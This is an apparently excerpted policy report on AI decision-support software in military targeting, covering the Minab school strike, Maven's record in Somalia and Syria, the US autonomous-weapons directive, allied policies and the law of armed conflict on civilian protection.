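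Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to expect more of software than the contract promises. Palantir may be right about its contract, but an officer with a thousand targets to review is unlikely to know the terms. An on-screen warning such as "latest image: 2019, use of building not rechecked" would have been more useful.

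### Why nobody caught the error

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that faulty historical data would make Minab a human error, not a machine error. It blames a lack of diligence, probably made worse by the cuts to civilian-protection staff, though it says AI tools were almost certainly involved in some of the work on the target. The paper is right that commanders and analysts must answer for the strike, but bad data only partly explains how it happened. The wrong record had been in the database for years without leading to any deaths before the site was added to a strike list and every later check missed the error.

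The second explanation is haste. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, and the officials said this cut the time for finalising targets. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has presented similar speed as a triumph. In remarks replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, he said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, this would mean about five minutes per target, assuming 12-hour days. Sankar has a commercial interest in the claim, but it describes the same reduction in planning time that the investigators list among the causes.

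An extra week might have saved the school, but only if someone had used it to look at new evidence, for example by ordering a new image or searching the system that held the 2019 note. If the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all read the same file with the same old image, the third reader is nearly as likely to be fooled as the first.

The third explanation is that the teams responsible for looking for civilians lost staff. The Biden administration expanded these teams after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Hegseth's cuts left fewer than 20 people across several of the teams, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine.

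A civilian-harm team would have had a better chance of catching the error than another reader of the target file, because its work includes mapping the civilian surroundings and estimating who is present. The officials were not sure the team would have caught it. They also said that commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning and operations, so even ten people might never have seen the file, and restoring the posts would not change that by itself.

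These explanations are compatible, and all of them may be true. Working out which mattered most would take evidence that the Pentagon probably has:

- **Earlier war plans.** If the site was on a target list that staff had reviewed at a normal pace before 2026, haste was probably not the main cause.
- **Maven's logs.** They may record who opened the file, for how long, and whether the age of the image was on the screen. An officer who saw the date and carried on made a different mistake from one who never saw it.
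- **The other targets from the first day.** Investigators could count how many had out-of-date records, which of those someone caught, and whether the person who caught them had more time or a different source of information.
- **A blind repeat.** Former members of the civilian-harm teams could review the original Minab file, mixed in with sound ones. If most of them rejected it, the cuts and the decision to exclude the team would look much more important.

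A final report that only listed the contributing factors would leave this question open and do little to help Congress choose among a better database, a slower process and more staff.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot establish whether AI generally makes civilian deaths more or less common. The best-known attempt to find out uses records from Somalia, where the United States has fought the armed group Al Shabaab for more than a decade. In *Maven's dawn*, Namir Shabibi (2026) used data from Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, to compare the two years before Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, and the table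 adds deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate per strike accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be due to chance, since one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes.

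The other difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which lifted a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. A retired American brigadier general told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for targets "changed dramatically". The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that forces could now kill anyone they judged to be a member of Al Shabaab, whereas previously the person usually had to pose a threat to the United States. The directive also required less coordination between agencies before a strike. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that approval moved from the White House to lower levels of command. Any of these changes could have increased strikes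 and civilian deaths without any AI.

It's also unclear how much the troops used Maven, since those in Kraus's account disconnected it. Maven arrived in December 2017 but may not have affected strikes until later, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

The casualty data have changed too. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported an Airwars estimate that 71 to 139 civilians had been killed in Somalia since 2007. The American military had admitted to two at the time. The minimum figures in the new analysis add up to 104 for just four years, so Airwars must have added or reclassified cases since 2020. Such revisions are normal, but better records for one period than the other would distort the comparison.

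Splitting the earlier period would help separate the effect of the looser rules from Maven's, though the numbers would still be small. The nine months from March to December 2017 had the looser rules but not Maven. If strikes and deaths jumped during those months, the rules would be the more likely cause. If they jumped only after December, the case against Maven would be stronger.

Shabibi does not claim to prove that Maven caused the rise, and The Intercept acknowledges the other factors. The more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia, is fair. But so many things changed at once that the study would probably miss a small benefit or a small harm.

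### A vehicle in Barisha

Individual cases can show more about what the software did. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance covered the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was on his way home with two friends after work at an olive press. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The two friends died, and Barakat lost an arm.

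The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book.

Barakat says the men were farm labourers. If so, the software still made no error, because it detected a vehicle that was there. The mistake was judging the people inside to be a threat, which could not be established from a yellow box. A commander in the middle of a raid had very little time to find out. Without Maven, perhaps nobody would have noticed the men, so an accurate detection followed by poor judgement put them in danger.

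After American strikes in Iraq in early 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify the targets. Airwars reports that the Pentagon later acknowledged that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His death does not establish that Maven made a mistake, since the target may have been correct and al-Rawi merely nearby.

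### Whether software can protect civilians

The case for software is that it can check every image of every target and does not get tired. An analyst in the tenth hour of a shift may not notice a new wall or a painted playground, while a program can compare this year's image with the one on file and flag both changes. Minab is a good example, because the changes to the site were visible from space for years and software is good at comparing images.

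Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to reject it and inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the source is anonymous, and an anomaly could be anything from a school listed as a target to a mistyped coordinate. It would be more informative to know whether the function flags the Minab file as it stood on 27 February, and how many valid targets it flags by mistake.

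There is little other evidence. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published response includes no data. The best-known accounts of Maven detecting what people missed both involve targets, the vehicle in Barisha and a person hiding in bushes in Somalia. Maven may well be as good at detecting civilian objects such as playgrounds, but there seems to be no published trial comparing how many civilian objects analysts miss with and without it.

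Such a tool could also make review worse if people relied on it too much. Suppose ten target files are out of date, and analysts alone would catch eight while the software alone would catch seven. If the analysts keep checking every file as carefully as before, and they and the software tend to miss different things, fewer than one bad file would get through on average. If the analysts check only the files that the software flags, at least three would get through, compared with two if there were no software. The staff who expected Maven to warn them about Minab were already inclined to rely on the software's flags in this way.

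Software that makes each strike safer for civilians may not reduce the total number killed if the number of strikes rises. If Maven had cut civilian deaths per strike in Somalia by a quarter, the increase from 64 strikes to 153 would still have raised the minimum death toll from 25 to about 45.

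## National policies on how much may be automated

A government could make the checks that failed at Minab mandatory, for example by requiring a recent image of every target before anyone approves a strike. But most published rules on military autonomy are about weapons that choose their own targets. A program that proposes targets to an officer may fall outside those rules, even if the officer accepts nearly all of them.

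The United States probably has the most detailed public rules of the allies compared here, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update them.

### What the American directive requires

Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first American policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The latest public version of that policy, Directive 3000.09, is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

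The directive requires "appropriate" human judgement but does not define the word, and it does not require a person to approve each attack. A person can exercise judgement well before the weapon fires. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy any launcher it finds in one valley during the next hour. The commander has judged the valley, the hour and the type of target, but nobody has judged the particular vehicle that the drone attacks. Whether that is appropriate might depend on how much civilian traffic the valley has.

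Even specialists have misstated Pentagon policy in public. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said it required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called this simply wrong. CSIS was discussing the 2012 directive, but the 2023 version contains no such rule either.

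The directive requires three senior officials to review many autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. Among other things, the officials must verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that its design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles.

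The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the rule on human judgement.

### How the directive treats finding and ranking targets

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it clearly doesn't cover a program that only marks launchers in satellite images for intelligence analysts. Whether it covers Maven is less clear. The directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system", and the dictionary counts a weapon's related equipment and personnel as part of the system. A lawyer could argue that Maven becomes related equipment when it sends a strike order to an aircraft. General Donahue called Maven a weapons system, but the Pentagon discloses little about how it applies the directive to particular systems.

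Even if Maven counted as a weapon system, it would be semi-autonomous as long as a person chose each target. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to identify and track potential targets, cue them to an operator, prioritise selected targets and time the shot, provided the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews, so the Pentagon could automate all the work before the operator's choice of targets without one.

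The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A specific group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks, not a model of tank. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if it attacks three launchers an officer has picked out on a road, but autonomous if the officer tells it to attack any launcher of a given model.

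That is a sensible way to classify missiles, but when applied to target lists, it depends entirely on a person's final choice and sets no minimum for how carefully they make it. An Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender would still count as having selected the target, even though the software had done most of the selecting.

The definition also doesn't quite match Maven's ranked lists. It mentions "prioritizing selected targets", which suggests that an operator has already chosen them, while a system that ranks candidates influences the choice before anyone makes it. But the functions in the definition are only examples, and they include cueing potential targets, so a strict reader would struggle to exclude ranking based on this wording.

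Classifying Maven as semi-autonomous would still bring it under some useful rules. The directive requires realistic testing, trained operators and monitoring for changes that make new tests necessary. It also requires an interface that operators can readily understand, for instance one that shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's. With such an interface, the staff who expected Maven to flag outdated information before the Minab strike might have realized that it would not.

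The directive requires rigorous testing of AI inside weapons, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is too broad when it reports that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. That description is fair for software that the Pentagon does not treat as part of a weapon.

### Principles without an enforcer

The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, still apply to decision-support software outside the directive. One requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A 2021 memo added six tenets for implementing responsible AI, emphasizing oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

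In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a rare review of whether project teams follow the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials, each working on a different AI project. The projects included tools for identifying targets automatically and for supporting tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

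Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to establish a reliable rate for the whole department, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The answers on monitoring are still worrying for target detection. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, an algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and soldiers could respond only because they were monitoring its performance.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the broadcaster that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff about them had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. Project managers may therefore struggle to get advice on keeping humans in charge of targeting tools.

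### The presidential memorandum

In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" force. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that on 9 January Hegseth also ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reads this as a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. The phrase set off the dispute with Anthropic, and it sets the law as the only limit on what the Pentagon may do with a model. Existing policies are stricter than the law in places, so the Pentagon could loosen them and still act lawfully.

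The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's four policy "pillars" of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

The adoption pillar calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The assurance pillar requires every AI system in the national security agencies, which would include decision-support software, to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A program that adds the launcher to a target list on its own would meet this definition if an officer could see the entry and delete it. A weapon that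 starts an attack on its own would arguably meet it too, if an officer were watching and could abort the attack.

The memorandum's accountability pillar makes commanders accountable for meeting obligations on censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy, but it does not establish who is responsible for a strike. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", but it also does not order the Pentagon to remove the phrase from the directive.

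Some rules for targeting software could also appear in other documents. The memorandum ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems, standard testing methods and a classified annex. If the annex contained limits on target generation, the public would not see them.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected a week later in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left time to analyse the risks and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host American forces. After such an incident, the United States could lose the use of bases or airspace, so an enemy would have a reason to provoke one by deceiving a system that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

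Two of Gallego's questions covered AI decision-support systems as well as weapons. One asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops caused by "targeting recommendations" from these systems. The other asked which civilian-harm staff were responsible for the systems' risks, which would be hard to answer because Central Command's team is down to one person.

### A targeting doctrine the public cannot read

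Directive 3000.09 barely covers target lists, which are governed mainly by the military's joint targeting doctrine. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the Pentagon had approved a new version of the doctrine in April without announcing it. The document is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018.

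A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". It envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

How big a change this would be depends on what the AI initiates. A program that spots the launcher and sends a second drone for a closer look is still decision support, though it does more on its own than usual. A program that fires a missile unless an officer objects is an autonomous weapon, which under the directive would need senior review unless exempt. It is unclear from the published quotations which kind of action the planners had in mind, and they may well have meant both.

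Asked about the change, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That doesn't contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. The statement also leaves open whether "critical" decisions include adding a building to the target list, though they surely include approving a strike.

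The doctrine acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. NSPM-11, issued in June, does not provide them for strikes either. The revised doctrine contains new material on reducing civilian harm, which the Joint Staff calls one of its key updates. Good guidance would help, but Hegseth has cut most of the staff who would have put it into practice.

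### Whether the revised directive exists

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. That week the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* treated the update as still to come. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) described the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 as the current procedure. No revised text appears to have become public by 5 December.

The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Outsiders don't yet know what a new directive would change, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy.

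The public debate over what the directive should contain has mostly been about definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) argues for updating the existing terms. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, goes further. It argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and missiles, while the important decisions are moving into the software that directs them. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

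Bondar and Mande are right that it makes little sense to regulate the missile and ignore the program that chooses its target. But their definition would still leave out Maven as the Pentagon describes it, and Gospel and Lavender too, because a person approves each target. They also write that the directive would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which is much broader and, read literally, could include a program that sorts satellite images. The Pentagon would have to choose between these versions, and only the broader one would cover decision support.

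A practical objection to the broader version is that it could delay updates. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon needs new senior reviews if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. In 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps retrained its tool overnight for snow. If three senior officials had needed to approve that retraining, possibly twice, the corps's analysts would have had a worse tool while they waited.

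Wood and Hamilton describe the same problem for AI in weapons: testing a model can take longer than building the next one. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that they could review systems during development. For targeting software, the Pentagon could also apply the directive's rules on testing, training and interfaces without its senior reviews. That would cover the weaknesses seen at Minab without making every update wait for an under secretary's review.

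### What Congress has done

Congress made one direct change in its annual defence authorization act for 2026. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that the defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a successor. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology and estimate how long the waiver will last. This is useful for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon needs no waiver for software that the directive doesn't cover, so Congress gets no notice of it.

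The same act created a committee of senior officials to set policy on advanced AI and required a standard way of assessing the models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The assessments could include models that rank targets, but they would not measure how long an officer looks at a model's output.

The bills for 2027 are more ambitious. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add detail that the directive lacks. According to Liang, the bill's requirements include human supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the bill as essentially banning the use of AI to apply lethal force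 without appropriate human judgment.

The records could matter most for decision support, because investigators could use a log of what the software recommended and why to compare its mistakes with the reviewers'. It is unclear whether the bill would require such logs from Maven. The committee based much of its text on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the version published by the U.S. Senate (2026) ties the duty to monitor deployed systems to "autonomous weapons systems". The Pentagon's test office would also have to check that covered systems work in realistic conditions, though the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

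The House committee's version would cover decision support more directly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, lawmakers worried about AI-generated target lists want the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". Liang finds the House text less specific than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon, which would decide most of the details.

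Bills from other senators use different wording. Adam Schiff's, in the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), would define an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Because of the "or", a system that only identified targets by itself would qualify, though it would still have to be a weapon system. Mark Kelly's bill, published by the U.S. Congress, would go further, covering any autonomous weapon system "or artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates. That plainly includes Maven, along with a great deal of software unrelated to targets.

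None of these proposals had become law by early December. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July and that a Senate vote to begin debate failed. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that parts of the final bill, including a proposed command for autonomous warfare, were still unsettled in December.

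If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and a Democratic majority will have to write new ones. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the language on human judgement has a good chance of returning.

### Britain and "context-appropriate" involvement

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, from weapons to office software, so it covers decision support for targeting. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI.

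British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence explained this phrase in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper, when discussing weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could supervise the system in real time or set its limits beforehand. British policy therefore resembles American policy more than the talk of humans in the loop suggests, and a commander who sends a drone into a valley for an hour might satisfy either policy.

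The phrase gives even less guidance for decision support, because someone is always involved, whether for 20 minutes or 20 seconds. JSP 936 leaves the project team to work out what suits the context, so targeting staff need a more specific rule from their own commanders, such as a minimum check for each kind of target. The planners who proposed "automation by default, human by exception" could argue that this is compatible with JSP 936, at least for routine steps.

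### Five other allies

France's best-known text on the subject is a 2021 opinion by its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister. The committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partially autonomous ones if they remain under human command. These categories are for weapons. They would permit a program that finds a launcher and recommends an attack, but they include no particular instruction on how an officer should check the recommendation.

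German governments have made a similar political commitment. The 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control. However, the agreement is only a promise between governing parties, and it does not address software whose output a person approves.

Dutch policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control". Two Dutch advisory bodies explained in 2015 that people can exercise this control in a "wider loop", which includes choosing the target and planning the attack before anyone activates the weapon. The government largely accepted their advice. The idea is sensible, but it depends on people doing that earlier work. If software has found the target, ranked it and chosen the weapon, people have already given up much of the control that the policy relies on.

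Australia has described its approach as a "system of control". Its 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons lists safeguards at every stage from design and legal review to training and targeting procedures. The paper comes closer to covering decision support because it treats targeting as one of the stages where people exercise control. A later report from Australian defence scientists, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, covers military AI more broadly, but it is a research paper, not official policy.

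Canada's 2017 defence policy promised to maintain "appropriate human involvement" in the use of military capabilities that can exert lethal force. Whether a target list counts as such a capability is debatable. Canada's better-known directive on automated decision-making covers administrative decisions, such as those on benefits and permits, not military strikes.

All five governments may have more specific targeting rules in classified orders, as Britain and the United States do. The public texts mostly cover whether a machine may attack by itself, so an ally would have to ask how a French or Canadian officer checks a recommended target.

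### What Israel has published

The Israeli military's account of its procedure is more specific about target generation than the American directive or the British policy. It describes separate roles for an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander. If everyone had followed that procedure, Lavender's output alone would not have been enough to nominate anyone as a target.

But Israel wrote this public description of its internal rules in response to criticism. It sets no minimum review time or number of sources, and it conflicts with the officers' testimony about Lavender. The Israeli case suggests that the quality of published policies is a poor basis for ranking allies. An ally with a vague policy and patient reviewers could delegate less than one with a precise policy whose reviewers spend 20 seconds on each target.

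### What NATO and the Political Declaration add

NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles of responsible use with the alliance's first AI strategy in 2021. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Apart from lawfulness, the list closely follows the Pentagon's five principles and repeats their phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The principles apply to AI in general, including decision support.

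The principles give little guidance on how much to delegate. The two headquarters hunting the launcher could both comply, even though one delegates far more to its software than the other, because each could name a responsible officer, keep records, test the software and provide a way to switch it off. A coalition partner can still use the principles to ask useful questions, such as whether anyone can trace why the launcher came first on the list.

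The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada. It explicitly covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under the declaration, states should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses and should train the people who use or approve AI systems to understand the systems' limits. This training is meant to reduce automation bias, a problem that few of the national texts address so directly.

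The declaration is not legally binding and does not specify which targeting steps need a person or how thorough a check has to be. Its drafting also shows how hard it is to agree on firm limits. The first version, in February 2023, called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version states endorsed that November left this out.

### The policies compared

The last column of the table lists any formal waivers a text provides for. A standard such as "appropriate" rarely needs a waiver, since the people applying it can decide that less human involvement is appropriate.

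| Country or group | Text | Is AI-DSS covered? | Human role required | Who can waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only if it counts as part of a weapon system | Design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews, and Congress must be told |
| United States | AI principles (2020) and tenets (2021) | Yes | Appropriate judgement and care | The tenets are a memo, so teams can depart from them without a formal waiver |
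| United Kingdom | JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, along with other defence AI | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | The standard already varies with the context |
| France | Ethics committee opinion (2021) | No, it concerns weapons | Human command over partially autonomous weapons | The opinion is only advice to the minister |
| Germany | Coalition agreement (2021) | No, it concerns weapons | No lethal weapons completely beyond human control | A later government can change the commitment |
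| Netherlands | Government policy on autonomous weapons | Indirectly, because planning counts towards control | Meaningful human control | The government can change the policy |
| Australia | Paper for United Nations talks (2019) | Indirectly, through targeting procedures | Human control at several stages | The paper describes an approach, not a binding rule |
| Canada | Defence policy (2017) | Unclear | "Appropriate human involvement" in lethal force | The government can change the policy |
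| Israel | IDF public account (2024, updated 2026) | Yes | Analyst examines, intelligence officer approves, commander decides | Unclear, though officers say the army authorised a shortcut |
| NATO | Principles of responsible use (2021) | Yes | Appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | Each member applies the principles itself |
| Endorsing states | Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | Trained users, with senior oversight of high-consequence uses | It is not binding, so any state can depart from it |

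## Legal duties that allies share and those they do not

Governments can change or waive most of the policies in the table, but the law of armed conflict binds them regardless of policy. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes the different policy phrases used by Australia's coalition partners as resting on "one legal substrate". This is true of the basic duties in an attack, but less true of how to treat doubt about a target, which economic targets count as military, and whether lawyers must review targeting software before soldiers use it.

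### Three duties that bind people

The principle of distinction allows attacks on military objectives and fighters, but not on civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm. For example, if a smaller bomb would destroy a launcher in a shed at the edge of town just as well, staff can't use a larger one merely because the extra deaths would still be proportionate.

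These duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and they also bind countries outside the treaty as customary law. The treaty places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That wording can cover an officer who puts a launcher on a target list as well as a commander who approves the strike.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these rules, says that people must make the legal judgements. In its observations at the front of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC accepts that software may inform those judgements, but says that relying solely on one system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is "unlikely to satisfy" the law. An officer who checked only that the target was a man, as described in testimony about Lavender, was relying almost solely on the system's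 output.

Trabucco and Larsen (2025) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study for the Danish defence ministry, that a commander can't escape blame for civilian deaths by pointing to a recommendation from Gospel. Proving a crime may still be difficult. Blanchard and Bruun warn that investigators may be unable to trace how a system reached its output, particularly if it shaped the early stages of targeting. A war crimes conviction usually requires proof of what a particular person knew or intended, whereas a state can be responsible for inadequate precautions even if nobody meant harm.

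### What a reasonable commander needs to know about a score

Courts judge a commander by what was reasonable at the time, not by how the attack turned out. This standard goes back to the Nuremberg trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind. The judges acquitted him on that charge because of what he knew at the time. In the 2003 Galić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

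Suppose a program gives the launcher's suspected driver a score of 83 out of 100 without explaining why. Trabucco and Larsen point out that the commander can't see how such a system reached its conclusion or confirm that it worked as intended. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, adds that even excellent test results may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain them.

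A commander needs to know how often the score is wrong at the threshold in use, and whether the tests resembled current conditions, such as how many families have fled their homes, but doesn't need to understand every calculation. In the invented example earlier, only 74 percent of the flags were correct even at the strict threshold. The law sets no minimum percentage, but a commander who knew that figure and had time to look for other evidence, but didn't, could hardly claim to have done everything feasible.

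If nobody tells the commander a system's error rate, much of the fault lies with the people who put the system into service. Trabucco and Larsen recommend giving Danish commanders information about a system's training, testing and risks. They also argue that a commander with reasonable doubts about a system's reliability must stop using it, even if higher headquarters has ordered its use.

In AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow*, Tal Mimran, who has taken part in Israeli targeting deliberations, describes how overreliance on an AI decision-support system can lead to a rule that officers must explain any decision not to follow it. Officers who follow a recommendation should also have to explain why, because that decision may kill someone.

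The time available affects which checks are feasible. A commander can't check much in the last minute before a launcher fires. An army that has kept a building in its target bank for months has less excuse for not checking it. The time pressure an army creates by choosing to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of a war doesn't make checks unfeasible in the same way that an incoming missile does. The ICRC notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

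Better software may also raise the standard for what counts as reasonable. If staff can get a new satellite image within minutes, a commander who relies on an old one will find that choice harder to justify. Trabucco and Larsen think rising expectations of certainty could even make some commanders too cautious.

### Who has joined the protocol

Thirty of NATO's 32 members are party to Additional Protocol I. The exceptions are the United States, which signed but never ratified it, and Turkey, which did neither. Israel also did neither, and Iran signed without ratifying, so the protocol did not apply as a treaty between the United States, Israel and Iran in the 2026 war. Customary law governed their strikes. It often matches the protocol, but governments disagree about some of the details.

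When in doubt, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that places such as homes and schools are not in military use. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained no such presumption. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

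The revision brought American guidance much closer to the treaty. Britain reads the treaty narrowly. When it ratified in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information, and doesn't override the duty to protect troops. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that an army needs thoroughly verified information before it targets a civilian for taking part in hostilities, and must verify carefully when in doubt.

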